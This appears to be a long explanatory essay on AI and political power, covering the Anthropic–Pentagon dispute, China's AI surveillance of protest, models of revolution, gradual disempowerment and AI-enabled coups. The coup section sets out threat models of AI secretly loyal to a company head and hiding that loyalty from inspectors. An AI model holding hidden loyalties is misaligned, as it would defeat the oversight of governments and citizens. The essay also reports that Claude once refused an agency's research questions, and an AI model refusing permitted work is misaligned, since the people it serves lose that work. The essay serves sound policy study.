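The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. It has a point, since voters did not elect Anthropic and cannot remove it. But the law may allow more than people expect. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

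Negotiations broke down, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. Anthropic said the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the company remove its restrictions. In June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them 18 days later.

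Anthropic sued in two courts and got two answers:

- In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The company had spoken publicly about AI policy, and the judge found that the government had punished it for doing so.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not require proof of bad intent. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused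 to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The appeals court judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier.

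Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 15 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request five days later. They argued that Hegseth had announced the designation first and found reasons afterwards, citing the four days between his announcement and the formal decision (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The challenge was still pending in mid-November.

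The Pentagon found other suppliers without needing to win in court. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. One company's refusal made the government's work less convenient. A refusal by all the leading companies would have been a serious obstacle, but they compete for the same contracts.

### The White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an agreement with Trump at the White House on 29 September, four days after the company lost its appeal. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI also signed it. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign.

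The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the results. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says laws or regulations could adopt these measures later.

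All of these duties fall on companies. They might help stop an AI from disobeying its makers, but they don't limit what a government may do with an AI that obeys. The two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over do not appear in the reported terms.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the new name extends "superintelligence" to today's systems. This could cause confusion abroad, because when an American agency announces a "super intelligence" programme, foreign analysts will have to find out whether it is a bid for world power or a routine use of existing AI.

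### Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American officials talk as if there were a race. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and says that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else. Many people who want to race hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". They expect that the first country to build superintelligence will be able to control it and will overpower all the others. Anyone who believes this has reason to race even on weak evidence that China is racing too, because they would see coming second as disastrous.

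Rendall and colleagues find little sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China does not talk or behave in public as though it were, and they do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the early nuclear programmes. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a race has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from government support and light regulation.

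This kind of mistake has happened before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to be far ahead. The air force's high estimates of Soviet strength had supported its own requests for more missiles.

Some Chinese companies, however, openly aim to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is now his company's primary objective, and they count Alibaba among the companies explicitly pursuing superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also described AGI as his goal. A company's ambition is not a government programme, but in China the two may be closely linked. The lack of public signs of a government programme is also weaker evidence of its absence than it looks, since a government that took the dominance doctrine seriously would have good reason to hide its work.

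The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world would probably not let its rival buy the chips needed to build one.

The United States and China are clearly competing to have the best AI industry and the best-equipped army. The public evidence does not show that the Chinese government is racing to build a superintelligence, and the evidence that Washington is doing so comes more from speeches than from programmes. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could decide it has to join the race if it comes to believe the American account of it.

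## Does AI surveillance prevent protest?

AI surveillance probably makes local unrest in China somewhat less likely. The evidence suggests a weaker effect than China's 2017 plan claimed when it called AI irreplaceable for keeping society stable. In November 2022, crowds in several large cities demonstrated against the government despite the surveillance, though it helped the police find many of the protesters afterwards.

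### From a camera to a police visit

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs and other Muslim peoples. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform and hired a security company to take it apart. The process works roughly like this:

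1. Machines and officials collect data on everyone. Cameras film faces and vehicles, checkpoints log who passes, and "wifi sniffers" pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones. Other records cover electricity use, petrol stations and parcels. Officials also visit people at home and enter details such as their height, blood type, religion and activities abroad.
2. The platform links these records to each person's national identity number, so that an officer can look up a whole life at once.
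3. Software searches the records for irregularities. Much of it seems to follow simple rules: if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, investigate the driver. Using too much electricity can also trigger an alert, and so can leaving one's home district without permission.
4. The platform sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person and may search their phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. The officer then reports whether the person needs further investigation.
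5. Police interrogate some of these people. Depending on how dangerous they seem, the authorities may confine them to their district or send them to prison or a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

A former teacher, whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu, said officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them that new phones came with it in the country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt they asked for. Soon afterwards they took him to a camp.

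The Chinese government justifies the system as a defence against terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered serious attacks, including the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. But the app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom use their front door and those who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Human Rights Watch concluded that catching terrorists was not a central goal.

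Human Rights Watch studied a 2017 version of the app and could not log in, so it does not know how sophisticated the central computers were. But the system needed a lot of human labour. The authorities in Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents since 2014, and one official wrote that colleagues' eyes were red from the work. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep this up indefinitely.

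### What language models add

Language models could take over much of that work, because they can read and summarise records that officers once went through by hand. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories. According to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, the resulting profiles estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public.

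Chinese police are also exploring the DeepSeek model for surveillance, data analysis and writing reports, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The German broadcaster DW describes a police dashboard that works out who knows whom from how often cameras film people together, a task that once required teams of officers to follow suspects. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) adds that the Communist Party has created market incentives for private companies to develop censorship tools.

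Language models can also catch what a list of banned words would miss. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a director at the speech recognition company iFlytek said that its software can help police infer whether someone is discussing a crime in a roundabout way, and that its speech model supports 202 Chinese dialects. He was promoting his company's product, but if he is right, code words and local dialects will protect people less than they used to.

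AI surveillance tools should let a few officers watch many more people. No one knows whether they reduce protest, because nobody has published a good test. The best measurements are of the facial recognition systems that Chinese police bought in the 2010s.

### The "AI-tocracy" study

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China and whether unrest leads police to buy more of it. They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database that software compiles from news reports. They searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. They found 28,023 public security contracts, including one for a system in Heilongjiang province that had to cover at least 30 million people.

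Simply comparing protest levels in places with more and less AI surveillance would be misleading. Police buy AI where they expect unrest, so the places with the most AI could also have the most protests, even if the technology reduces protest.

The economists used the weather to get around this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular town join them, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably responsible. The economists used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with unrest elsewhere. Local weather alone did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption that weather affected purchases only through unrest.

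Unrest led police to buy more AI. When a prefecture, an area that usually contains a city and the countryside around it, had 18 extra events of unrest, its police bought about 0.7 extra AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. In standard deviations, a measure of typical variation, a rise of one in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 in purchases. The estimates based on weather were larger, at around 0.35 to 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs.

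The researchers tested whether the purchases worked by looking at quarters when the weather made unrest more likely. Such weather increased unrest less where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in their stock of AI reduced the weather's effect by about 25%, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

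Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. If the result arose simply because well-run local governments have both more technology and calmer citizens, these purchases should have shown the same pattern. Past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result either.

The companies also gained. In the two years after its first police contract following unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such a contract also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting. The paper concludes that China's government and its facial recognition industry strengthen each other, because unrest leads the government to order software, the orders pay for better software, and the better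 software helps the government control later unrest. Other governments can then buy the software. Geedge, for example, has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Vanderbilt University.

### How far does the result go?

The estimate of one quarter is imprecise. The study's standard errors allow for anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

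The effect also appears only when the weather favours unrest. In a quarter with average weather, prefectures had almost the same amount of unrest whether their police had bought a lot of AI or a little. The paper does not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random. A police force that bought it may have recruited more informers at the same time, and the study could not separate the effects of the two, though controlling for police hiring hardly changed the result.

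Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, though the results were similar for each kind. The records of these events all came from news reports. If police who bought AI also became better at keeping unrest out of the news, that would appear in the data as less unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest.

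Finally, researchers cannot tell from contracts why unrest fell. Police may have arrested the organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they saw the cameras. The difference matters to a ruler because organisers in prison cannot protest, but people who stayed at home out of fear may join a protest once they see others doing so.

### Who pays for better surveillance

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied what Chinese local governments did once they knew more about their citizens. He argued that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everybody reasonably content, for instance with schools and hospitals. With digital surveillance, the ruler can identify and arrest the most determined opponents and spend less on everyone else.

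Xu compared how counties changed after introducing digital surveillance with counties that introduced it at other times. Surveillance led counties to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) draws on this work to argue that surveillance makes both repression and buying people off cheaper and more precise.

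Xu's method assumes that the counties would have followed similar trends without surveillance. If officials installed surveillance because they expected trouble, arrests might have risen anyway. More arrests also do not prove there were fewer protests. But if he is right, surveillance harms even people who would never protest, because the government has less need to please them.

The evidence from Russia and Iran is weaker, because neither country offers a comparison as good as the Chinese ones. Moscow's police have used cameras in the metro to detain known protesters, sometimes before they reached a demonstration. These detentions don't show how many people would have protested without the cameras. Russia also introduced long prison sentences in 2022 for criticising its war in Ukraine, which alone could have kept people at home. Iran announced in 2023 that it would use cameras to identify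 women who went out without a headscarf, and many women continued to do so.

### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, according to the official count. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had trapped the residents or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Urumqi, then in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. In Shanghai some shouted for Xi Jinping to step down.

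These cities were full of cameras, and Urumqi was the capital of the most closely watched region in the country. Most of the protesters there were reportedly Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority, while Uyghurs largely stayed away. This pattern is consistent with surveillance deterring the people who have most to fear from it.

Many of the protesters elsewhere had never been activists, so a system that looks for known troublemakers was unlikely to flag them. They also decided to protest within days, or even hours, of the fire. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, expects people in China to remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder and cause economic or personal distress. The Covid restrictions had caused both across the country.

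This is compatible with the results of *AI-tocracy*. If surveillance weakens the effect of bad news by a quarter, or even a half, people will still protest if the news is bad enough.

The police were more effective afterwards. They stopped people in the street and searched their phones for VPNs and foreign apps such as Telegram, as officers in Xinjiang had done for years. They also traced people whose phones had been near the protests. One man in Beijing told reporters that he had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way. The police rang him the next day because they had detected his phone in the area, and about 20 minutes later officers were at his door. The authorities held some protesters for months, including Cao Zhixin, a young book editor in Beijing who was released on bail in April 2023.

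The street protests mostly ended within days, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its Covid restrictions. The protests were not the only reason, since the government had begun to relax the restrictions before the fire and the virus was already spreading out of control. Because the arrests and the concession came so close together, nobody can tell how well the arrests alone would have worked.

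### Does surveillance leave rulers less informed?

Some critics think surveillance defeats itself because people who know that the state is listening hide their opinions, so the government collects more data but learns less from it. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. AI could make this worse. If a model is trained on censored text, its training data lacks the complaints that the censors removed, and its output may lead the government to believe that everyone is happy.

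People in China seem to hide their political views. When Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) asked Chinese citizens directly whether they supported the Communist Party, over 90% said yes. The researchers also used a method that hides each person's answer. Respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, and the researchers compared the totals with those of a group whose list left out the sensitive statement. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%, so a ruler who trusted ordinary polls would overestimate it by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers did not test how much of that gap surveillance causes, and people had reasons to be careful long before smart cameras existed.

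Models can also inherit the effects of censorship. Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and separately on the Chinese Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more negative words, and the difference carried over when they used both versions to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. Their software was much simpler than today's models, though, and they did not test whether this effect would make the police worse at finding dissidents.

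The main reply is that surveillance records what people do as well as what they say. Someone can praise the party in every conversation and still carry a trackable phone to a demonstration. Movements, purchases and contacts are harder to fake than opinions. Xu similarly argues that digital surveillance helps solve a dictator's information problem.

The Chinese government also avoids part of the problem by leaving some criticism online. Karpa and colleagues cite research finding that censors concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. Other complaints stay up, so the government can still read them. Without them, it would depend on local officials and the security services, who may tell it whatever suits them.

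Better technology does not fully remove that dependence. The Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, which gives them a reason to file many reports whether or not they have found anything. The central government may then receive a lot of worthless data about harmless people.

The critics are probably right that surveillance is a poor guide to public opinion, but it is much better at finding particular opponents. A government with good surveillance may know exactly where its few hundred best-known opponents are and still not know that millions of other people are close to losing patience.

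### Surveillance of protest in democracies

Democracies buy similar technology. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including the Xinjiang platform, Moscow's Sfera facial recognition system, British police vans that scan faces in the street and American cameras that read number plates. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that make abuse easier, such as weak rules against misuse and police use of administrative records. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government.

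The six systems are not a representative sample, because the study includes only systems with enough public information in English. It compares how governments design and run them, not how much harm the systems do, and includes both a Dutch program that checks welfare claims and an Israeli one that picks military targets.

A surveillance system shared by many separate bodies can escape scrutiny because nobody is responsible for the whole of it. In the United States, for example, the company Flock Safety runs number plate cameras for thousands of police forces, which can search one another's data. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published an analysis of more than 12 million searches made over about ten months. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Those were a tiny share of the total, and some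 may have concerned real crimes. Millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump during the same period, so the cameras did not stop everyone from protesting.

The police have a reasonable case for some of this surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police made nearly a thousand arrests with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, and many of the people they caught were wanted for serious crimes. But the vans that carry these cameras can also be used to find a protester in a march, and the main safeguard against this is the list of faces that officers load into the system.

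Hungary, an EU member whose democratic standing was in dispute, tried to deter protest with facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the police to ban the annual Pride march in Budapest and to use the technology to identify anyone who attended. Participants risked fines of up to about €500. Organisers said well over 100,000 people marched anyway in June, which would make it the largest Pride in the country's history. The police announced in July that they would not take action against people who had attended, so it is unknown how many would have marched again after being fined.

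## Can a government that needs neither soldiers nor workers be overthrown?

Dictators who lose power illegally usually lose it to people who work for them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32, while another 30 leaders gave way to public pressure for democracy.

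A government that had replaced its soldiers and workers with machines would have fewer people to fear, and it would probably be very hard for a crowd to overthrow. But it would still depend on whoever built, repaired and commanded the machines. No government is close to this position in 2026, and the writers most worried about it are thinking of AI far more capable than today's.

### How a crowd forms

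An unpopular government can survive for decades because each unhappy person waits for others to move first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) turns this idea into a simple model of a riot. Each person in the crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The threshold is low for somebody with little to lose and high for a cautious person with a good job.

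Suppose 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window without any encouragement. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

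His general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(r(t)) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r(t). If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting at the next moment. The riot stops growing when r(t + 1) equals r(t).

In this model, a slight change in fear can start or prevent a riot. If cameras raised every threshold in the original crowd by one, nobody would break the first window. If people in the second crowd became slightly bolder, lowering each threshold by one, all 100 would riot. Police who knew the thresholds could prevent a riot by arresting one person.

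Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the threshold model with more realistic people, who occasionally join too early, hold back or go home. With this small amount of randomness, one missing person mattered less, and riots sometimes started even in crowds with too few natural instigators. Both effects were stronger in larger groups. If that is right, arresting a few likely leaders is an unreliable way to protect the government of a large country.

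People also lie about their political views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes how a person chooses which side to support in public. Joining the stronger side brings rewards and safety, but hiding one's real opinion is unpleasant. While the opposition looks weak, many people who hate the government pretend to support it. Once a few more speak out, opposition becomes safer, others stop pretending, and a government that looked secure can collapse.

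Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

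The theory is hard to test, because after any revolution someone can claim that people had been hiding their opinions. It also cannot predict when a revolution will happen. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that revolutions would surprise nobody if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. AI surveillance cannot yet show a ruler what people privately prefer.

### When does a revolt pay?

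Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, while the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked what people stand to gain from revolt. In the simplest version of the model in their 2006 book, a rich elite receives a share θ of the country's income. A revolution would destroy a share μ of the country's income and give the revolutionaries the rest. They gain from revolting if θ > μ, that is, if the elite's share is larger than the share destroyed.

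For example, suppose that 100 people have a total income of 1,000. Ten of them receive 600, and the other 90 share 400, or about 4.4 each. A revolution that destroys 30% of income leaves 700, which gives each of the 90 about 7.8. A revolution that destroys 70% leaves them only about 3.3 each, so they are better off not revolting.

The elite can avoid a revolution by sharing its income, but the poor have reason to doubt that the sharing will last. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the threat of revolution may force the elite to accept democracy. In the published version, they add that the threat is greatest when people have the least to lose by revolting, for example in a recession, when the poor have less income. When the economy recovers, the elite can take its concessions back. This is a commitment problem, the inability of a state or ruler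 to bind itself today not to exploit greater power tomorrow. The vote helps to solve it by giving the poor power that lasts after the threat of revolt has passed. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) gives the example of Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which introduced democratic reforms after revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848.

AI could raise both θ, the elite's share of income, and μ, the share at risk in a revolt. If machines did most of the work, wages would shrink and the machines' owners would receive most of the income, so people would have more to gain from a revolt. But an economy that ran on a few huge data centres would be easy to wreck, and a ruler might threaten to wreck it himself. If θ rose from 60% to 90% while μ rose from 30% to 95%, people would no longer gain from a revolt.

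The simple condition also assumes that the revolution succeeds. Suppose that the elite receives 90% of the country's income, that a revolution would destroy half of all income, and that rebels who fail get nothing. If a revolt has a one in ten chance of success, the rebels can expect 5% of the country's present income. They already have 10%, so they do better by not revolting. At those odds, rebels would expect to gain only if the elite took more than 95%.

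If AI made the economy ten times as large, 10% of it would equal all of today's income. A ruler could then afford to keep people prosperous without giving them any power, but they could not stop him if he changed his mind.

Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objected that Acemoglu and Robinson ignore the difficulty of getting people to act together. Each person in a crowd of a million makes almost no difference to the outcome but can still go to prison, so it is safer to stay home and benefit if the others win. Apolte is right that a shared interest in revolt does not by itself produce one, and Granovetter's and Kuran's models help to explain how people sometimes manage to act together anyway. But a machine that reliably punished the first few people to act would make this harder.

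### Soldiers who refuse and workers who strike

A crowd seldom defeats an army in battle. It has a much better chance if the soldiers refuse to fight.

The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people are willing to join them. A big crowd is likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, so soldiers are reluctant to shoot at it. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces were much more likely to succeed.

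These figures do not prove that peaceful methods caused the successes, since people may choose them when a government already looks weak. Defections can be a result of success as well as a cause. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, the army and, to a lesser extent, the secret police repressed the uprising of December 1989 half-heartedly until they saw that they could not save the regime. A group of lesser officials and retired officers, who had been plotting for some time, then took advantage of the revolt. Soldiers were watching one another and the crowd, much as rioters do in Granovetter's model.

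One commander's refusal is not enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government arrested him, and his army entered the city under a new commander and, with other Chinese troops, killed hundreds of people or more. Rulers can also recruit soldiers who have few ties to the crowd. In Bahrain in 2011, protests drew a larger share of the population than almost any earlier campaign had needed to win. The monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops and security forces that included many foreigners, who are perhaps the closest human equivalent to a machine army.

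Uprisings were failing more often before AI could have contributed much. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth attributed the decline partly to smaller crowds and too much reliance on street demonstrations rather than strikes, which can do more damage.

Strikes have brought down governments that the army would not fight. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the regular army refused to fire on them. Workers across Germany went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. If he had had machines to run the power stations, ministries and central bank, he could have stayed in power.

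### When the state stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their power over the state without anybody planning to take it. States look after their citizens partly because voters demand it, but also because they need taxes, workers, officials and soldiers. That need gives some protection even to people under a dictator. If AI supplied all these things, governments would lose a reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

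Governments could begin replacing officials and soldiers with AI for sensible reasons. An AI official works all night and does not take bribes. An army that uses AI may beat one that does not, so no defence ministry wants to fall behind. Rulers may also prefer an obedient AI because it does not build up a following of its own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Each replacement removes someone who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as the population's last resort, and they expect a sufficiently advanced security force to detect and stop unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

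Some writers compare a government that needs neither soldiers nor workers to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and therefore needs little from taxpayers. Such a state can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Many oil producers are dictatorships, but political scientists disagree about how far oil explains this, and Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil.

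Oil paid for much of the Shah of Iran's government, so he did not depend heavily on taxpayers. But he did depend on oil workers. They went on strike in autumn 1978, and by the end of December Iran had stopped exporting oil. This suggests that to withstand a strike like this, a ruler needs an income that is independent of workers as well as taxpayers. AI might eventually provide one.

Pensioners are a more hopeful case. They seldom do paid work and don't fight, yet democracies have not taken away their vote, and politicians court them because they use it. So people can keep political power after the state stops needing their labour. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among younger people who work and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether voting rights would survive if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

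The danger could arise well before full automation. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, argues that a ruler who needs only a small group of supporters can keep them loyal with private rewards and neglect everybody else. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on loyalty can pay 500,000 soldiers $2,000 each, or 5,000 technicians $200,000 each. AI would help him rely on technicians instead of soldiers, even if it never replaced the technicians.

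### Coups from the top

A small group with the right machines might not wait for the state to drift away from its citizens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a few people, or even one, could seize a country. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons and breaking into computers, together with robots that can do the work of soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors see three risk factors:

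1. AI workers or soldiers might be openly loyal to one leader. A human official has to be won over and may later object, but developers could train AI to put that leader's orders above the law.
2. AI might be secretly loyal to someone. It would appear to serve the army or the government while working for, say, the head of the company that made it.
3. A few people might have sole access to the most capable AI. They could get better advice than all their opponents and find weaknesses that nobody else could see.

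These risks reinforce one another. For example, someone with sole access to advanced AI could use it to hide secret loyalties that outside inspectors lack the skill to find.

The head of state is an obvious suspect because he already has so much lawful power. He often commands the armed forces, so he can demand machines that obey him and present this as ordinary military discipline. In a war or an emergency, he can say there is no time for safeguards. He can also keep the best systems to himself on grounds of national security.

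In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson distinguished between a military coup and an "executive coup", in which an elected leader removes the limits on his own power. He thinks established democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive ones. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader who attempts an executive coup today has to keep judges, officials and party members on his side, usually with an ideology they can accept, but he would not need to persuade AI officials.

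American soldiers are a particular obstacle because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson suggested that current law might allow robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. Automating the army could therefore remove the protection that soldiers' loyalty provides, which nobody had thought to write down.

A plotter would not need the support of the whole army. Davidson cited the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already succeeded. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems to be winning. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce victory early. A minority can win if everyone else hesitates, and machines that do nothing in a constitutional crisis could have the same effect.

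Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two doubtful steps with a probability of about 40% each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether his answer should be higher because either a president or a company might try. He thought the risk was very large in China and Russia, where the leaders have already gathered a great deal of power.

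### Could safeguards stop a president?

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. Governments and companies would agree that AI must obey the law, must not help with a coup, and must not serve a party's interests. Technical measures would enforce these rules, including independent tests for secret loyalties and security strong enough to restrain a company's own executives. Finally, several groups would share control. Armies would buy AI from more than one developer, no individual would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and legislators and outside auditors would know what the most capable systems could do.

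Dictators have long used a similar method to protect themselves. Saddam Hussein kept separate forces so that no general commanding one of them could overthrow him. Forethought proposes dividing control so that the head of state couldn't seize power either.

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone, and that many people who would take an easy chance to seize power would not work hard to create one. They also hope that powerful people will support the safeguards now, while they are still unsure who would benefit from a coup.

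Forethought recommends that contracts restrict what governments may do with AI, but recent experience gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Anthropic insisted on such restrictions in 2026, and the Pentagon excluded it and turned to its competitors. A government can easily avoid restrictions that only one supplier insists on. Legislation would be harder to avoid, but a president with a loyal majority could change it.

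Machines that obey the law would also need a way to determine what it is. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law supports them. An AI that always sided with the president would be dangerous, but many people would not want an AI to settle such disputes itself. The problem is worse in a dictatorship, because the ruler can make whatever he wants legal. Forethought says its safeguards are designed for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

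A single national AI project would make several of these safeguards harder to use. Without a competing developer, outsiders might be unable to check the project's work, and the whole army could depend on one supplier. Forethought therefore opposes centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. But Davidson told AXRP that a project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the present arrangement, because little now restrains the companies or the president.

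### The weak points of a machine army

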